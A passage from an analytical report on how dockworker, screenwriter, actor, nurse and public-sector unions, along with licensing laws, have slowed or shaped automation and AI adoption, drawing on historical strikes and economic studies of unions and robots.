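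Figures for all ILA ports support the employers' case more strongly. Between 2019 and 2023, hours rose by 13.4% and tonnage by only 5.1%, so cargo per hour fell by about 7%. But the pandemic badly disrupted ports in those years, and these totals don't show what automated cranes would have changed.

International rankings also don't settle whether automation improves port performance. Asian ports took 13 of the top 20 places in the World Bank's container port index for 2023, and some of Asia's largest ports are heavily automated. But the American ports that do worst in such studies are on the West Coast, the only US coast with fully autonomous cranes. Chirls, in *This U.S. state just banned public funding for port automation*, attributes their poor performance to congestion, labour constraints and bottlenecks on land.

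Some union leaders think employers automate ports for reasons other than speed. Gary Herrera, who heads the ILWU's Los Angeles local, told a conference of dockworkers in Lisbon in November 2025 that employers automate mainly to destroy bargaining power, according to Random Lengths News' *People Over Profit* (2025). He has an interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, a terminal no faster than its rivals could still be worth building because it would be harder for workers to shut down.

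### Automation disputes in 2026

Dockworkers have also turned to legislatures. In March 2026 Washington State made permanent a ban, due to expire at the end of 2031, on using public money for automated port equipment. The ban applies to remotely operated machines even where a person can take control, so it is stricter than the ILA's contract. It doesn't stop a private terminal operator from buying the same machines with its own money.

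In Australia, the Maritime Union is fighting the ports company DP World's plan to introduce automated trucks at its four container terminals. The union says the programme could threaten up to a thousand jobs, about 60% of the dock workforce there. It also objects to software that would schedule dockworkers' shifts, which office staff now do. It wants a 28-hour week without loss of pay for those at risk. But it can't legally strike until its contract expires in 2028, so its power to shut the ports is of little use if the trucks arrive before then. According to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (2026), the union has therefore bought advertisements telling other Australians that their jobs are next.

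### What the unions sold and what they stopped

On the West Coast, dockworkers largely bargained over the pace of automation and their compensation for it, and did not prevent it. Keesling estimates that higher productivity saved employers nearly $4.1 billion in labour costs between 1960 and 1977. Under the 1960 and 1966 agreements, employers promised to pay $62 million into the mechanization fund. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since employers also had to pay for cranes and containers, and dockworkers took much of their share as wages. Labour cost per hour nearly quadrupled while consumer prices about doubled. But the total paid to dockworkers at best kept up with prices, while cargo nearly tripled.

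Most of the loss fell on people who had no vote on the deal. The union protected its registered members and let their numbers shrink as they retired, so the men who would have replaced them were never hired. Those men would have been hard to organize because they didn't know they would have had the jobs.

The East and Gulf coasts don't fit this reading so well. ILA members work the same kind of ships and have similar leverage, yet they have so far kept out the fully autonomous cranes that the ILWU allowed. Eastern operators may have wanted those cranes less, but the union probably did prevent some automation, since employers spent months in 2024 fighting for much less automated machines. The union has to win the ban again in 2030, when the machines will presumably be better and the wages they would save will be 62% higher.

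Automation has not yet made dockworkers dispensable, even where employers have automated the most. The terminals that the 250 watchmen threatened to picket in 2026 included the Long Beach Container Terminal, where the trucks and cranes have no operators (PortNews, *250 watchmen authorise strike at busiest US container port complex*).

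## Do strikes and strong unions slow machines or speed them up?

The dockworkers' contracts suggest that a strong union can keep some machines out. But if Gary Herrera is right that port employers automate to escape the union, a strong union also gives them a reason to buy machines. Economists have described both effects in theory, and several have tried to measure them, mostly with data on industrial robots.

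### How the same union can do both

Unions and labour laws slow automation most directly by making it expensive to dismiss people. An employer who buys a machine to save on wages saves nothing while the displaced workers stay on the payroll. If they leave with large severance payments, these effectively add to the machine's price. Strict dismissal rules can also make a firm wary of any investment, because it will struggle to cut costs if sales fall.

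The opposite effect comes from hold-up, in which one side demands better terms after the other has sunk money into equipment it cannot run without them. *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2019) gives the example of cement kilns, which can be hundreds of metres long and are hard to move or put to another use. Once an owner has built a kiln, a strike leaves him paying for something that earns nothing, so the workers can ask for more than they could have before he built it.

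In the 2020 version of *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, Presidente puts this into a formula. In simplified notation, the wage is

w = β[R − (1 − σ)K]

where R is the firm's revenue, K is what its plant costs, σ is the share of that cost the owner loses if production stops, and β is the workers' bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Suppose revenue is 100, the plant costs 60 and β is one half. If the owner could recover the full cost of the plant, the workers would get half of 40, which is 20, and he would make a profit of 20. If he could recover nothing, they would get half of 100. He would then have 50 left to pay for a plant that cost 60, and if he had seen this coming he wouldn't have built it.

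He could respond by building less, or he could build a plant that runs on robots, which don't bargain. Presidente's model therefore predicts that strong labour institutions reduce investment in equipment that needs workers and increase investment in equipment that replaces them. Workers could avoid both outcomes by promising to be moderate, but they have a reason to break the promise once the machinery is in place. (The penalty for local stoppages in the 1960 West Coast dock agreement dealt with this problem.)

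An invented example shows how the risk of strikes can lead an owner to automate. A bottling plant employs 40 packers at $50,000 a year each, for a total of $2 million. A packing line that could replace them would cost $2.2 million a year, including the loan and maintenance, so the owner keeps the packers. A strike would cost him $1.5 million in lost orders. If the chance of a strike in any year is 10%, the expected cost is $150,000, which raises the cost of keeping the packers to $2.15 million, still less than the machine. If the chance rises to 20%, the packers cost $2.3 million and he buys the machine, even though wages haven't changed. The two options cost the same when the chance is a little over 13%, or about one strike every seven and a half years.

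Now suppose the law requires him to pay $60,000 to each packer he dismisses. That comes to $2.4 million, or $240,000 a year over the machine's ten-year life. This raises the machine's cost to $2.44 million a year, so he keeps the packers. He could also avoid the payments by waiting for packers to retire and not replacing them.

The calculation assumes nobody can stop the machine. If the packing line needs a few technicians who are as likely to strike, and whose strike would do as much damage, buying it doesn't protect the owner from strikes. The watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach had this kind of leverage even over an automated terminal.

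### Four strikes and the machines that followed

The best-known case of a machine built to defeat a strike is the self-acting spinning mule. A mule spun cotton on many spindles at once, but a skilled man had to wind the finished yarn onto them at an even tension. These spinners were well organized. *Industrial Change and the Progress of Labor in the English Cotton Industry* recounts that they struck in 1810 and 1818, when unions were still illegal, and lost both times. After Parliament legalized unions in 1824, they struck again, and this time the mill owners asked Richard Roberts, a Manchester machine maker, for a mule that would work by itself. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, repeats a story that he turned them down twice, saying he knew nothing about cotton spinning, before they appealed to his business partner. He patented his machine in March 1825.

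The strike seems to have hastened the invention, but it can't have been the only cause. Mill owners had wanted such a machine for years, and at least two other inventors had already built versions that worked badly, according to *Richard Roberts* in Grace's Guide. A third, Maurice de Jongh of Warrington, received a patent on the same day as Roberts. By one account from 1846, neither design worked properly until Roberts's firm bought de Jongh's patent and combined the two designs.

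The machine also came too late to affect the strike. It was not successful, although a newspaper reported its "complete success" in November 1825. Roberts had to patent an improved version in 1830 after development work that cost £12,000, and by 1839 his firm had recovered only £7,000 of this in profits. In 1836 many mill owners in Preston were still only thinking about converting their mules. The local newspaper reported that they mainly wanted to employ adults such as handloom weavers as attendants, partly because a new law restricted child labour.

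*The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) reports that spinners' wages had not risen before Roberts invented the self-acting mule. So the mill owners were probably reacting more to the spinners' strike than to the cost of labour. The machine then created lower-paid jobs, and wages fell for men who still worked the old mules.

The link between strikes and automation is weaker for American telephone operators. Operators in New England went on strike in April 1919, and in November AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, opened its first large dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia. A company could hardly plan and build a city exchange in seven months, so the strike can't have caused that one. Inventors had developed automatic switching decades earlier, and some of AT&T's small competitors already used it. The economists James Feigenbaum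 and Daniel Gross attribute AT&T's delay mainly to the difficulty of fitting the equipment into a company organized around operators. They also found that automatic switching paid off first in large markets. The strikes of 1919 may have strengthened the case for dial exchanges, but they mostly coincided with a change that was already under way, which AT&T didn't finish until the 1970s.

In September 1945, about 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers in New York went on strike for several days and brought much of the city's office work to a halt. Push-button elevators without operators were already common in small apartment buildings. Owners of large office buildings installed automatic elevators over the next two decades, once manufacturers had developed controls that could coordinate several cars. The strike probably hastened this by showing landlords how much damage a small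 group of workers could do. But landlords would surely have wanted to get rid of operators' wages anyway, because they were a large and permanent cost.

London's newspaper printers had strong unions that controlled hiring and for years kept out computer systems that would let journalists typeset their own articles. The printers lost their leverage when Rupert Murdoch's company equipped a new plant at Wapping, in east London, without an agreement with the unions and could print without them. When about 5,500 of its workers went on strike in January 1986, the company dismissed them and moved its four national papers to Wapping, where members of the electricians' union helped run the plant. The strike did not cause the automation, since the plant was already equipped, but it made it much cheaper for Murdoch to dismiss the people the new plant didn't need, because the law at the time allowed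 an employer to dismiss strikers without redundancy pay.

### Counting strikes and patents

People remember these strikes partly because machines followed them, which was not true of many others. To account for this, Aurich and Dittmar compared the number of strike reports in *The Times* with the number of patents for each industry in England and each year from 1790 to 1850. Each additional strike report was associated with 1.2% more patents in the industry that year, and with 2.3% more in textiles. After unions became legal in 1824, the link in textiles strengthened by a further 7.6% per report.

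The same pattern held after allowing for wages and output in each industry, and patents rose with strikes rather than before them. The new textile patents tended to target tasks that non-union workers did, and women and less skilled workers in textile factories gained in pay relative to skilled men. The link disappears for the top 5% of textile patents by quality, so the strikes do not seem to have produced more of the best inventions.

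The draft is preliminary, and the timing of the patents is a little odd, because developing a machine usually takes longer than a year. Part of the effect may come from inventors who already had a design and patented it when a strike created a market. That would fit the history of the mule, since rival designs existed before the mill owners came to Roberts. If so, strikes made some inventions appear sooner but did not necessarily produce many that would otherwise never have appeared.

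### Comparing countries

In a 2020 paper, Presidente used data on 53 countries to test whether those with stronger labour institutions installed more robots. He compared each country's institutions in 1994 with its growth in robots per thousand workers between 1995 and 2013, allowing for income, population, schooling, ageing and the number of robots it already had. Countries with the strongest employee representation added about 0.9 more robots per thousand workers over the period than countries with the weakest. That difference is about twice the average country's 2013 level of 0.45.

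Union membership itself had no clear effect across all 53 countries. Among the richer countries of the OECD, a gap of 25 percentage points in membership, roughly the gap between the United States and Italy, was associated with 0.3 more robots per thousand workers, against an average of 0.8. But even there, membership explained only about 2.5% of the variation left after accounting for income and the other basic factors, while the protection of labour rights in a country's constitution explained 29%. A constitution changes slowly and reflects much else about a country, so it is hard to know whether Presidente is measuring workers' bargaining power or something that tends to come with it.

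The results also depend on the sample. In the 2019 version, which covered 35 OECD countries, he reported that institutions explained three times as much of the difference in robot use as ageing did. In the 2020 version, ageing explains at least as much as institutions on most of his measures. (Ageing matters because firms may buy robots when they run short of middle-aged workers.)

His second test is more convincing because it compares industries within the same country and year, which rules out explanations that affect all of a country's industries equally. He measured how many workers in each industry took part in strikes before 1995, then checked which industries bought more robots as the technology became cheaper, using the US price of semiconductors as a proxy for the price of robots. In OECD countries, a 10% fall in that price went with about 59 more robots a year in an industry with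 strike participation one standard deviation above average than in an average industry, or about 14% of typical yearly shipments. The link did not appear when he measured strikes by days lost per worker, though he thinks errors in the data may explain this.

As the hold-up theory predicts, Presidente also found that the link between labour institutions and robots was more than 20% stronger in industries with high sunk costs, such as car making, and that total investment in those industries was lower where labour was stronger.

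Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, found nearly the opposite when they studied dismissal laws. They compared eight groups of industries in 18 European countries and the United States. For each group in each country, they divided the growth in the number of robots between 2006 and 2016 by the number of workers employed in 2006. They then compared this figure with an average of nine scores for how strictly the country's law protected workers from dismissal. Stricter protection went with fewer new robots. This pattern held only for rules that restrict an employer's grounds for dismissing people. Rules about procedure made no clear difference, which makes sense if the cost of dismissal holds firms back.

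Traverso and colleagues expected hold-up to matter more in industries that use a lot of capital, and they found some sign of it. The more capital an industry used relative to its sales, the weaker the link between strict dismissal laws and fewer robots, and in the most capital-intensive industries the link vanished. They interpret this as employers' desire to escape hold-up offsetting the cost of dismissal. Even in those industries, though, strict laws did not clearly go with more robots.

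### Inside the workplace

Comparisons between countries reveal little about individual factories. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) uses a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. About 7% of all the workplaces used robots, compared with 12% of those with a union, works council or similar body. Workplaces with such bodies tend to be larger and in different industries. After adjusting for such differences, workplaces with employee representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots. This difference is small in absolute terms but equal to about a fifth of the overall rate.

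Hold-up doesn't seem to explain why employee representation is linked to more automation. The link remained when Belloc and colleagues accounted for past strikes and employees' influence over dismissals. It disappeared when they accounted for employees' influence over training, the organization of work and working hours. They suggest that representatives make robots easier to introduce by arranging retraining and redesigning jobs, which also makes workers less inclined to resist them. Workers may even want robots that take over dangerous or exhausting tasks.

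Belloc and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't establish that representation caused the automation. To get closer to a causal estimate, they used the fact that workplaces covered by a sectoral or national wage agreement are more likely to have employee representatives. This gave a larger estimated effect. But the method works only if such agreements affect the use of robots solely through representation, and they could also encourage automation by raising pay.

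Research on German works councils looks more closely at what happens after robots arrive. A works council is an elected body of employees that has legal rights to be informed and consulted, and whose agreement is required on some matters. In Germany it can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it, but it can't bargain directly over wages. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied 17,721 production workers in 718 plants. They matched each worker in a plant that installed its first robots between 2015 and 2018 with a similar worker in a plant that had none. Both plants were in the same industry, and either both had a works council or both lacked one.

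In plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs after the robots arrived than similar workers in plants without robots. Workers in plants without a council saw no such gain. Older workers benefited most, because they find it harder to get another job. Workers doing routine manual tasks earned about 3.5% more than they otherwise would have, because the councils prevented pay cuts.

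The councils did this without keeping robots out. Findeisen and colleagues found no clear difference between plants with and without councils in how likely they were to adopt robots or in how many they had per worker. Plants with councils also trained a larger share of their workers. The gap was about 5 percentage points before the robots arrived, rose to almost 15 when they did, and then fell back to 7. Productivity later grew faster at these plants too. Perhaps a firm that must keep its workers buys robots only when the gain is large. But this comparison covers fewer than 300 plants, and those with councils may have better managers.

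The councils protected existing workers partly at the expense of outsiders. Plants with councils hired fewer new people around the time they installed robots than plants without them did, and total employment changed by about the same amount in both groups.

Huetsch (*Technological Change and Unions*, 2024) found a harsher version of this in the United States. He compared metropolitan areas with strong and weak unions in routine manual work, such as factory jobs, as automation spread after 1980. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of workers under 30 in these jobs fell by an additional 11% in strongly unionized areas, and their pay fell by an additional 9% relative to the average for such work. Total routine employment also fell faster there at first, but the decline in weakly unionized areas had mostly caught up by 2020.

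Huetsch attributes the early fall to the cost of dismissing workers. A firm that expects to buy more machines later, and knows layoffs will be expensive, stops hiring years in advance. So unions can speed up job losses before they affect the number of machines. As on the West Coast docks, the people who lose out are mostly those who never get hired. Huetsch also found that areas where young workers lost more of these jobs in the 1980s moved further towards the Republicans in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. If the connection is real, the political reaction came more than 30 years after the jobs disappeared.

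### Why the findings can all be true

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Traverso and colleagues studied laws that make dismissal difficult, which raise the cost of replacing people, while Presidente studied rights that help workers bargain and strike, which raise the cost of keeping them. The two don't always go together. Denmark, for example, has strong unions but fairly easy dismissal. Works councils have some power over dismissals and an interest in the firm's success, so they can help employers install robots while keeping current workers employed.

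The studies also measured robot use differently. Belloc and colleagues recorded whether a workplace used any robots at all, so a plant with one robot counted the same as a plant with a thousand. Presidente measured robots per thousand workers, which rises when a country loses workers, even if it buys no robots. Traverso and colleagues avoided that problem by dividing by employment at the start of the period.

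Even a strong correlation across countries can't show that unions cause automation. The car industry uses almost half of all industrial robots in the OECD and often has strong unions, so a country with many car factories will tend to have many robots and strong unions even if neither causes the other. Automation can also affect unions, because workers may be afraid to join one if their employer can threaten to replace them with machines. Statistical controls help, but dismissal laws hardly changed in the countries Traverso and colleagues studied, so their evidence amounts to a comparison of 19 legal systems that differ in many other ways. Presidente tried several methods of isolating the effect of institutions and concedes that none removes every doubt.

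### From robots to software

Nearly all of this evidence concerns machines that handle physical objects. The main exception comes from the survey that Belloc and colleagues used, which also asked managers whether they used data analytics to improve production or services. Managers at workplaces with employee representation were 3.8 percentage points more likely to say yes. But "data analytics" can mean anything from a sales dashboard to a machine-learning system, and the survey was done in 2019, before employers could buy software that competently writes reports or answers customers.

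Strikes and unions may affect the adoption of AI software and robots differently. An employer can often rent AI software by the month, and an office has much less money tied up in specialized equipment than a car factory. Office workers therefore have less opportunity for hold-up, and their employers have less reason to automate to escape it. But software also makes it easier to respond to a strike. Mill owners waited about five years for a self-acting mule that worked properly, whereas a company already testing a suitable AI system might expand its use during the strike.

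Dismissal rules apply whether a robot or a program replaces the worker, so they may matter more for office work than the ability to strike. German works councils also have a say over workplace monitoring and working hours, which gives them some influence over software that monitors employees or sets their shifts. After firms introduced robots, the councils' effect on job security was clearest where employers could easily find replacement workers. Where labour was scarce, firms kept their workers with or without a council.

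## Contracts and licences that limit AI: Hollywood, health care and law

Screenwriters were among the first office workers to strike over AI software. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), called a strike in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it lasted 148 days. Actors walked out that July, and their union, SAG-AFTRA, ended the strike after 118 days. Both groups also wanted better pay from streaming services, and both were bargaining with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streamers.

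Revising a script pays much less than writing one. Reynolds reports in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* that writers worried studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to fix them. This could save studios money even if the drafts were bad.

### What the 2023 contracts said

The writers' contract deals with this mostly by removing the saving. The WGA's own summary lists four clauses on AI, and the guild's later guidance for members fills in how they work:

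- AI isn't a writer, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and treatments that guild members write. If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI script to work on, it must pay and credit that person as the first writer.
- The studio must tell writers when material it gives them contains anything generated by AI.
- Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make them use it.
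- The guild reserves the right to argue that its contract or other law forbids studios from exploiting members' work to train AI.

Reynolds points out that the first clause, on pay and credit, covers only AI material that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. A studio might therefore be able to adapt an AI-generated story already published as, say, an e-book, and treat the writer as adapting somebody else's work.

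Another part of the contract, which doesn't mention AI, may have done more to protect jobs. It requires a studio to hire at least three writers for a series of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve episodes, and six for anything longer. Before the strike, studios had been giving more work to fewer writers, Henerson (2026) recalls in the guild's magazine. If AI lets one person do the work of three, a minimum staff removes most of the saving, much as the rule of one operator per crane does on the East Coast docks. But the minimum doesn't apply when a single writer writes every episode.

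Actors had to worry about copies of themselves as well as invented performers. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains the 2023 rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real person's voice or likeness. A producer must normally give an actor 48 hours' notice before a scan. The actor must sign a separate consent, and the producer must give a "reasonably specific description" of how it will use the replica. The producer needs new consent to use the replica in another project. Producers can't use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring those actors.

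A producer may refuse to hire anyone who refuses to be scanned, which weakens the consent requirement. During the strike, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, accused the studios of seeking "fictional consent", in which actors would sign away their likeness for a whole franchise on their first day at work. Asking for consent again for each project answers much of that complaint. A star can probably refuse a scan and keep the part, but being asked again doesn't help an extra who needs the day's pay and knows that someone else will agree.

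The contract was vaguer about synthetic performers, screen characters that AI generates without copying a particular actor. A producer who wanted to use one had to notify the union and bargain over it. SAG-AFTRA told members that it had never aimed to ban AI, that federal labour law limits what a union can insist on bargaining over, and that a ban wouldn't bind companies that have no contract with the union.

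The Directors Guild of America (DGA) had settled without a strike. Under its contract, a person must perform directors' duties, but studios need only consult directors about creative uses of AI.

### Training on old work

None of the three contracts stopped studios from using members' work to train AI. SAG-AFTRA claimed the same right as the writers to argue that training without consent was illegal, but its contract didn't include that right. The directors got meetings twice a year where they could raise payment for training. SAG-AFTRA said it couldn't win a ban in that round of bargaining, partly because the courts and the US Copyright Office were still considering the issue.

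Strikes are poorly suited to preventing AI training on writers' work. Strikers withhold future work, but the material a developer needs for training already exists, and the studios generally own it, so writers can't withdraw their old scripts.

The unions have therefore had to rely on persuasion and on other people's lawsuits. In December 2024 the writers' guild wrote to the heads of seven studios asking them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026) shows that the guild was still filing briefs in October 2026, in support of the *New York Times*'s case against Microsoft and OpenAI. SAG-AFTRA has done a little better in advertising. According to its announcement *Board Approves Commercials Contracts*, the 2025 agreement contains the union's first restrictions on using performers' work to train generative AI.

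### The writers' 2026 contract

The writers settled in April 2026 without striking. Their new contract keeps the 2023 clauses and adds one on AI training. According to the WGA, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio doesn't have to agree to pay.

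The guild put much of its effort into its health fund, which was running out of money. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the fund's reserves had fallen by $122 million in two years. Health care had become more expensive, and contributions had dropped because studios were ordering fewer shows and hiring fewer writers. A writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year for contributions to cover the average cost of care, but the earnings threshold for coverage was under $47,000.

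The guild expects the contract to bring the fund at least an additional $321 million over four years. Studios will supply $280 million of this, and most of the rest will come from an overfunded parental leave scheme. The studios' contribution will rise from 13% of writers' covered earnings to 16.75% by the second year. Members will also pay higher premiums and deductibles, and from July 2027 they will need to earn about $53,800 to qualify for coverage.

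RedShark News' *No more strikes?* suggests that writers gave up AI enforcement in exchange for money for their health fund. That is plausible, but nobody outside the talks can know whether the studios would have paid for AI training if the fund had been financially sound. The shortage of work had certainly weakened the guild. Members who have gone months without a job, and whose health insurance is at risk, can't easily threaten to spend another five months on strike without pay.

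The studios' top priority in all the 2026 talks was a longer period without strikes, and the writers agreed to a four-year contract instead of the usual three.

### The actors and "significant additional value"

By the time the actors negotiated, synthetic performers had become a more concrete worry, after an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood attracted a lot of publicity in 2025. Many people expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would make any producer using such a character pay into a fund what a human would have earned for the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites studio sources who said the AMPTP wouldn't consider the idea because studios weren't yet using synthetic performers.

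The two sides agreed on a test instead. Producers say they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or show. Before using one, they must notify the union and bargain. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) adds that the producer must show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with a digital replica as well as with a live actor. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union can ask why the producer can't use a digital replica of a paid actor.

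If a producer breaks the rule, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so the first few arbitrators will strongly influence what it means.

A made-up example shows how the arbitration rule differs from the Tilly Tax. Suppose a human actor would cost $50,000 for a role and a synthetic performer would cost $5,000 to generate. Under the tax, the synthetic performer would cost $55,000, so a producer would never choose it just to save money. Under the arbitration rule, suppose losing would cost the producer $150,000. If he thinks he has a 20% chance of losing, the synthetic performer's expected cost is $35,000 and he might use it. At 40%, the expected cost is $65,000 and he hires the actor. At 30%, the expected cost is the same as the actor's.

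Crabtree-Ireland expects uncertainty to work in the actors' favour, because studios dislike risk and a dispute would take about a month out of a shooting schedule. He may well be right for now, but uncertainty will help actors less if producers win some early cases and learn what they can get away with.

The contract also fixes several weaknesses in the 2023 rules on replicas. Producers can now make a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, and the contract gives these replicas the same protection as scanned ones. From July 2027, new productions will need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language. An actor who supplies a ready-made replica must receive at least the daily minimum for its use.

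The clause on strikes matters most for the actors' future leverage. Under the 2023 contract, a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had already consented to that use, so a striking actor's replica might have helped to break the strike. The new contract forbids this when the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.

The actors got much the same terms on AI training as the writers. A producer has to notify the union only if it is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company that is training a generative AI system to sell to the public. The requirement doesn't apply when a studio trains its own model on its own films, or when a developer copies the films without a licence.

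In the ratification vote, 91.42% voted yes on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. In 2023 the figures were 78.33% and 38.15%, as SAG-AFTRA reported at the time. So about 18% of eligible members voted for the 2026 contract, compared with about 30% for the 2023 one. Members who didn't vote may have been satisfied or assumed that it would pass anyway. Critics in the union thought the new test was too vague and objected to a four-year term when the technology was changing so quickly. The union can't strike over AI until the contract expires in June 2030.

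The directors also signed for four years. Their contract renews the rule that a person must do directors' work and, according to the DGA (2026), gives the director control over AI-generated footage. The second clause protects directors' authority as well as their jobs, because a studio could otherwise employ a director but have somebody else generate the missing scenes.

### Enforcement, and jobs the clauses can't protect

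One of the first major rulings on an AI clause involved Politico, whose contract with its journalists' union requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining over AI. Talking Biz News reports that the union won the arbitration after Politico introduced AI tools without meeting those obligations.

SAG-AFTRA has also accused a company of skipping this step. In May 2025 it filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees American labour law, against an Epic Games subsidiary that had used AI to give *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader the voice of the late James Earl Jones. Jones had reportedly signed over the rights to his voice, and Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* notes that the union was objecting instead to the lack of notice and bargaining.

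Jones's consent didn't help the actors who used to imitate him in video games. They lost work, and nobody needed their permission because the software wasn't copying them. Epic went further in April 2026, when it began letting people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add AI characters that talk with players, according to Carcasole in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

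Yale's contract with its unions requires 90 days' notice of new technology, but the unions say the university introduced an AI system called Clarity to clerical and technical workers without that notice. Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* describes library and office staff who say AI competes with their work or creates more of it.

All three disputes concern notice. Proving that an employer didn't give notice is fairly easy, and much easier than proving that a synthetic character lacks significant additional value. But an employer that loses such a case may be able to give notice, bargain for a while, and introduce the same software.

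Employment in film and television has fallen despite the contracts. The WGA says there are fewer writing jobs because the industry has shrunk, and falling production has also hurt directors and their crews. AI doesn't seem to have caused most of this. Studios cut back on new shows after 2023, and some production has moved abroad. A clause that requires a studio to hire six writers for a long series creates no jobs if the studio doesn't order the series. It is also hard to tell how much AI use the clauses have prevented, since studios may be hesitating for other reasons, including audiences' dislike of AI-made work.

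### Nurses, therapists and city workers

Nurses have leverage that writers lack, because a hospital can't postpone treating its patients until a strike ends. In January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses walked out of three private hospital systems in New York City. Their main concerns were staffing, health benefits and violence at work, but they also demanded limits on AI, and the contracts that ended the strike in February included AI safeguards.

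The hospitals kept running with temporary nurses. American law helps hospitals do this by requiring health care unions to give ten days' notice of a strike. But the replacements also had to be licensed nurses, which made them expensive. A hospital can't legally fill a nurse's post with software during a strike, even if the software could do part of the job, so the nurses' bargaining power depends on licensing law as well as on their union.

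In March 2026 therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, held a one-day strike partly over AI, which they feared Kaiser would use to replace some of their work. Kaiser said that AI supports its clinicians and doesn't replace their judgement. Both accounts could be accurate for now, because the therapists were worried about what Kaiser would do next. A one-day strike serves as a warning and costs the employer far less than a six-week strike like the one some New York nurses held.

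City workers in Oakland, California, got a deal without striking. Their union approved a strike on 22 October 2026 with 94.1% in favour, according to Newmoney.gr, a Greek business site. The workers feared that AI would monitor them and misjudge their performance. They wanted a promise that nobody would be dismissed or disciplined because of it, as well as advance notice, information about how the systems worked, and a right to bargain over their use.

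The city agreed to a three-year contract before the strike was due to begin on 5 November. It must retrain or transfer employees whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of dismissing them. Like the German works councils, the union protected current workers without keeping the technology out. The city can still shrink its workforce by not replacing employees who retire.

Some public employees have won more. In 2024 the Transport Workers Union obtained a veto over any plan to use autonomous vehicles at the transit authority in Columbus, Ohio. Others have turned to legislation, which can cover people who have no union. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed a bill that stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline people. Since December 2025, a New York law has protected state agency workers from replacement by AI.

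### Professions that use the law

Doctors, therapists and lawyers have an advantage over most workers because the law already forbids anyone without a licence to do their job. To keep software out, they can ask the state to treat it, or the company selling it, as an unlicensed practitioner, rather than having to win a strike.

Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy in August 2025, when its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act became law. Nobody may offer therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each violation.

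The law still allows much automation. Therapists can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, though they need the client's consent if it records or transcribes a session. AI can also draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The law sets no minimum number of therapists, and one therapist could perhaps approve plans for many more clients than before, much as one remote operator in Bayonne can run several cranes.

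The act is also hard to apply when people don't ask for therapy by name. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a company can keep its customers by no longer calling its product therapy. Someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce may not think of the conversation as treatment.

The legal profession relies on older rules against practising law without a licence. In January 2023 the start-up DoNotPay planned to have AI advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder, Joshua Browder, said he dropped the plan after state bar officials warned him that he could go to jail. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later took action against the company for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

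These rules keep software from appearing as a lawyer, but they don't stop people from asking a chatbot for help and then representing themselves. They also do little to protect junior lawyers and paralegals, who may be the most at risk. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers may use generative AI as long as they remain responsible for the work, so a partner can use it for research that a junior used to do.

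Utah has gone in the opposite direction from Illinois. It has an office that can relax rules for companies testing AI, and in January 2026 it announced a trial with the company Doctronic. Doctronic's system can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one, a small decision that had previously required a licensed person. The trial excludes controlled substances, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone.

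### What each one binds

The WGA (2026) agreement binds only the companies on an attached list and the major broadcast networks, so a new studio that makes films with AI and never hires a union writer can ignore it. The actors have tried to extend their protection slightly by keeping a producer who sells a replica responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same rules in writing. This rule still doesn't cover a company that generates its own performers and has never dealt with the union.

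The other problem is that contracts expire. The writers' and actors' contracts both end in mid-2030, and their unions, like the East Coast dockworkers, will then have to win their AI clauses again. But a union can also improve a clause when a contract expires, as the actors did with their clause on the use of replicas during strikes.

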